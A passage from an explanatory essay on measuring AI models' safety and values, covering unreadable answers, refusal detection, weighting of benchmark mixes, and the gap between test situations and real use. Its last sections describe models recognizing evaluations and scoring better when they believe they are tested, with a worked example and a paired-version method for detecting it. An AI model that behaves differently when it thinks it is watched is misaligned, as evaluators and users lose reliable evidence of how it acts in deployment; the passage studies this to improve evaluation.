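Gringras faced a related problem with multiple-choice answers that his program could not read. He counted them as unsafe in one analysis and left them out of another. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety rate by 14.7 points when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and by 10.7 when they were left out. The step-by-step scaffold lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate by 1.6 points in the first analysis but raised it by 0.6 in the second. Counting unreadable answers as unsafe makes sense for someone who needs a usable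 answer, but for a claim about values, an unreadable answer is not evidence of a bad one.

Recognizing refusals in free text can also introduce errors. Gringras compared a judge model with a simple rule that searches for typical refusal phrases. The two agreed poorly (κ = 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Relying on the rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings.

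A refusal may also be what the researcher wants to measure, for instance if she wants to know whether a model takes sides on abortion at all. It is therefore best to report the refusal rate separately and to calculate the value score under more than one assumption about the missing answers. If the order of the models stays the same under all plausible assumptions, the refusals do not cast doubt on the ranking.

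### Test situations and actual use

If all the test situations differ from actual use in the same way, the variance between them does not capture that difference. For example, if every dilemma in a test is short, clearly worded and free of distracting detail, models may respond to these features in the same way throughout. If they do, the standard error will be small, but the average will still be wrong for long, untidy conversations.

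The average effect also depends on the mix of situations. The 7.3-point loss under map-reduce is an average over Gringras's four benchmarks, weighted by the number of questions in each. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 19.3 points on questions about misconceptions, but raised it by 0.4 points on sycophancy and by 8.4 points on questions that test refusals. If a product's users asked only the last two kinds of question, in equal numbers, the same data would predict a gain of 4.4 points. A researcher who knows roughly how often each kind of situation occurs in use can weight the averages accordingly, but public benchmarks rarely include this information.

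The problem is harder when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Gringras cites research showing that leading models increasingly distinguish evaluation from deployment, though he did not examine this himself. Suppose model A scores 6 for care when it thinks it is being tested and 5 otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of test situations and wrongly takes 5% of real requests to be tests, it averages 5.80 in the test and 5.05 in use. Model B scores 5.5 everywhere, so A scores 0.30 points higher than B in the test but 0.45 points lower in use.

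More test situations of the same kind would only make the wrong order look more certain. Reliability could even increase as models got better at recognizing tests. If A recognized every test, it would score 6 in every situation, with no variation to indicate a problem.

Researchers can look for such effects by presenting the same situation in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary request. Treating the two versions as a fixed facet gives the average shift between them and shows whether that shift differs between models. Matching results are reassuring only to the extent that the second version is convincing, because a model may detect signs of a test that the researcher overlooked. Using situations from real conversations, with the users' consent and without identifying details, reduces this risk. These situations are harder to score and to match across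 models, so a study may have to accept a larger standard error to get a universe of situations closer to the one its claim covers.
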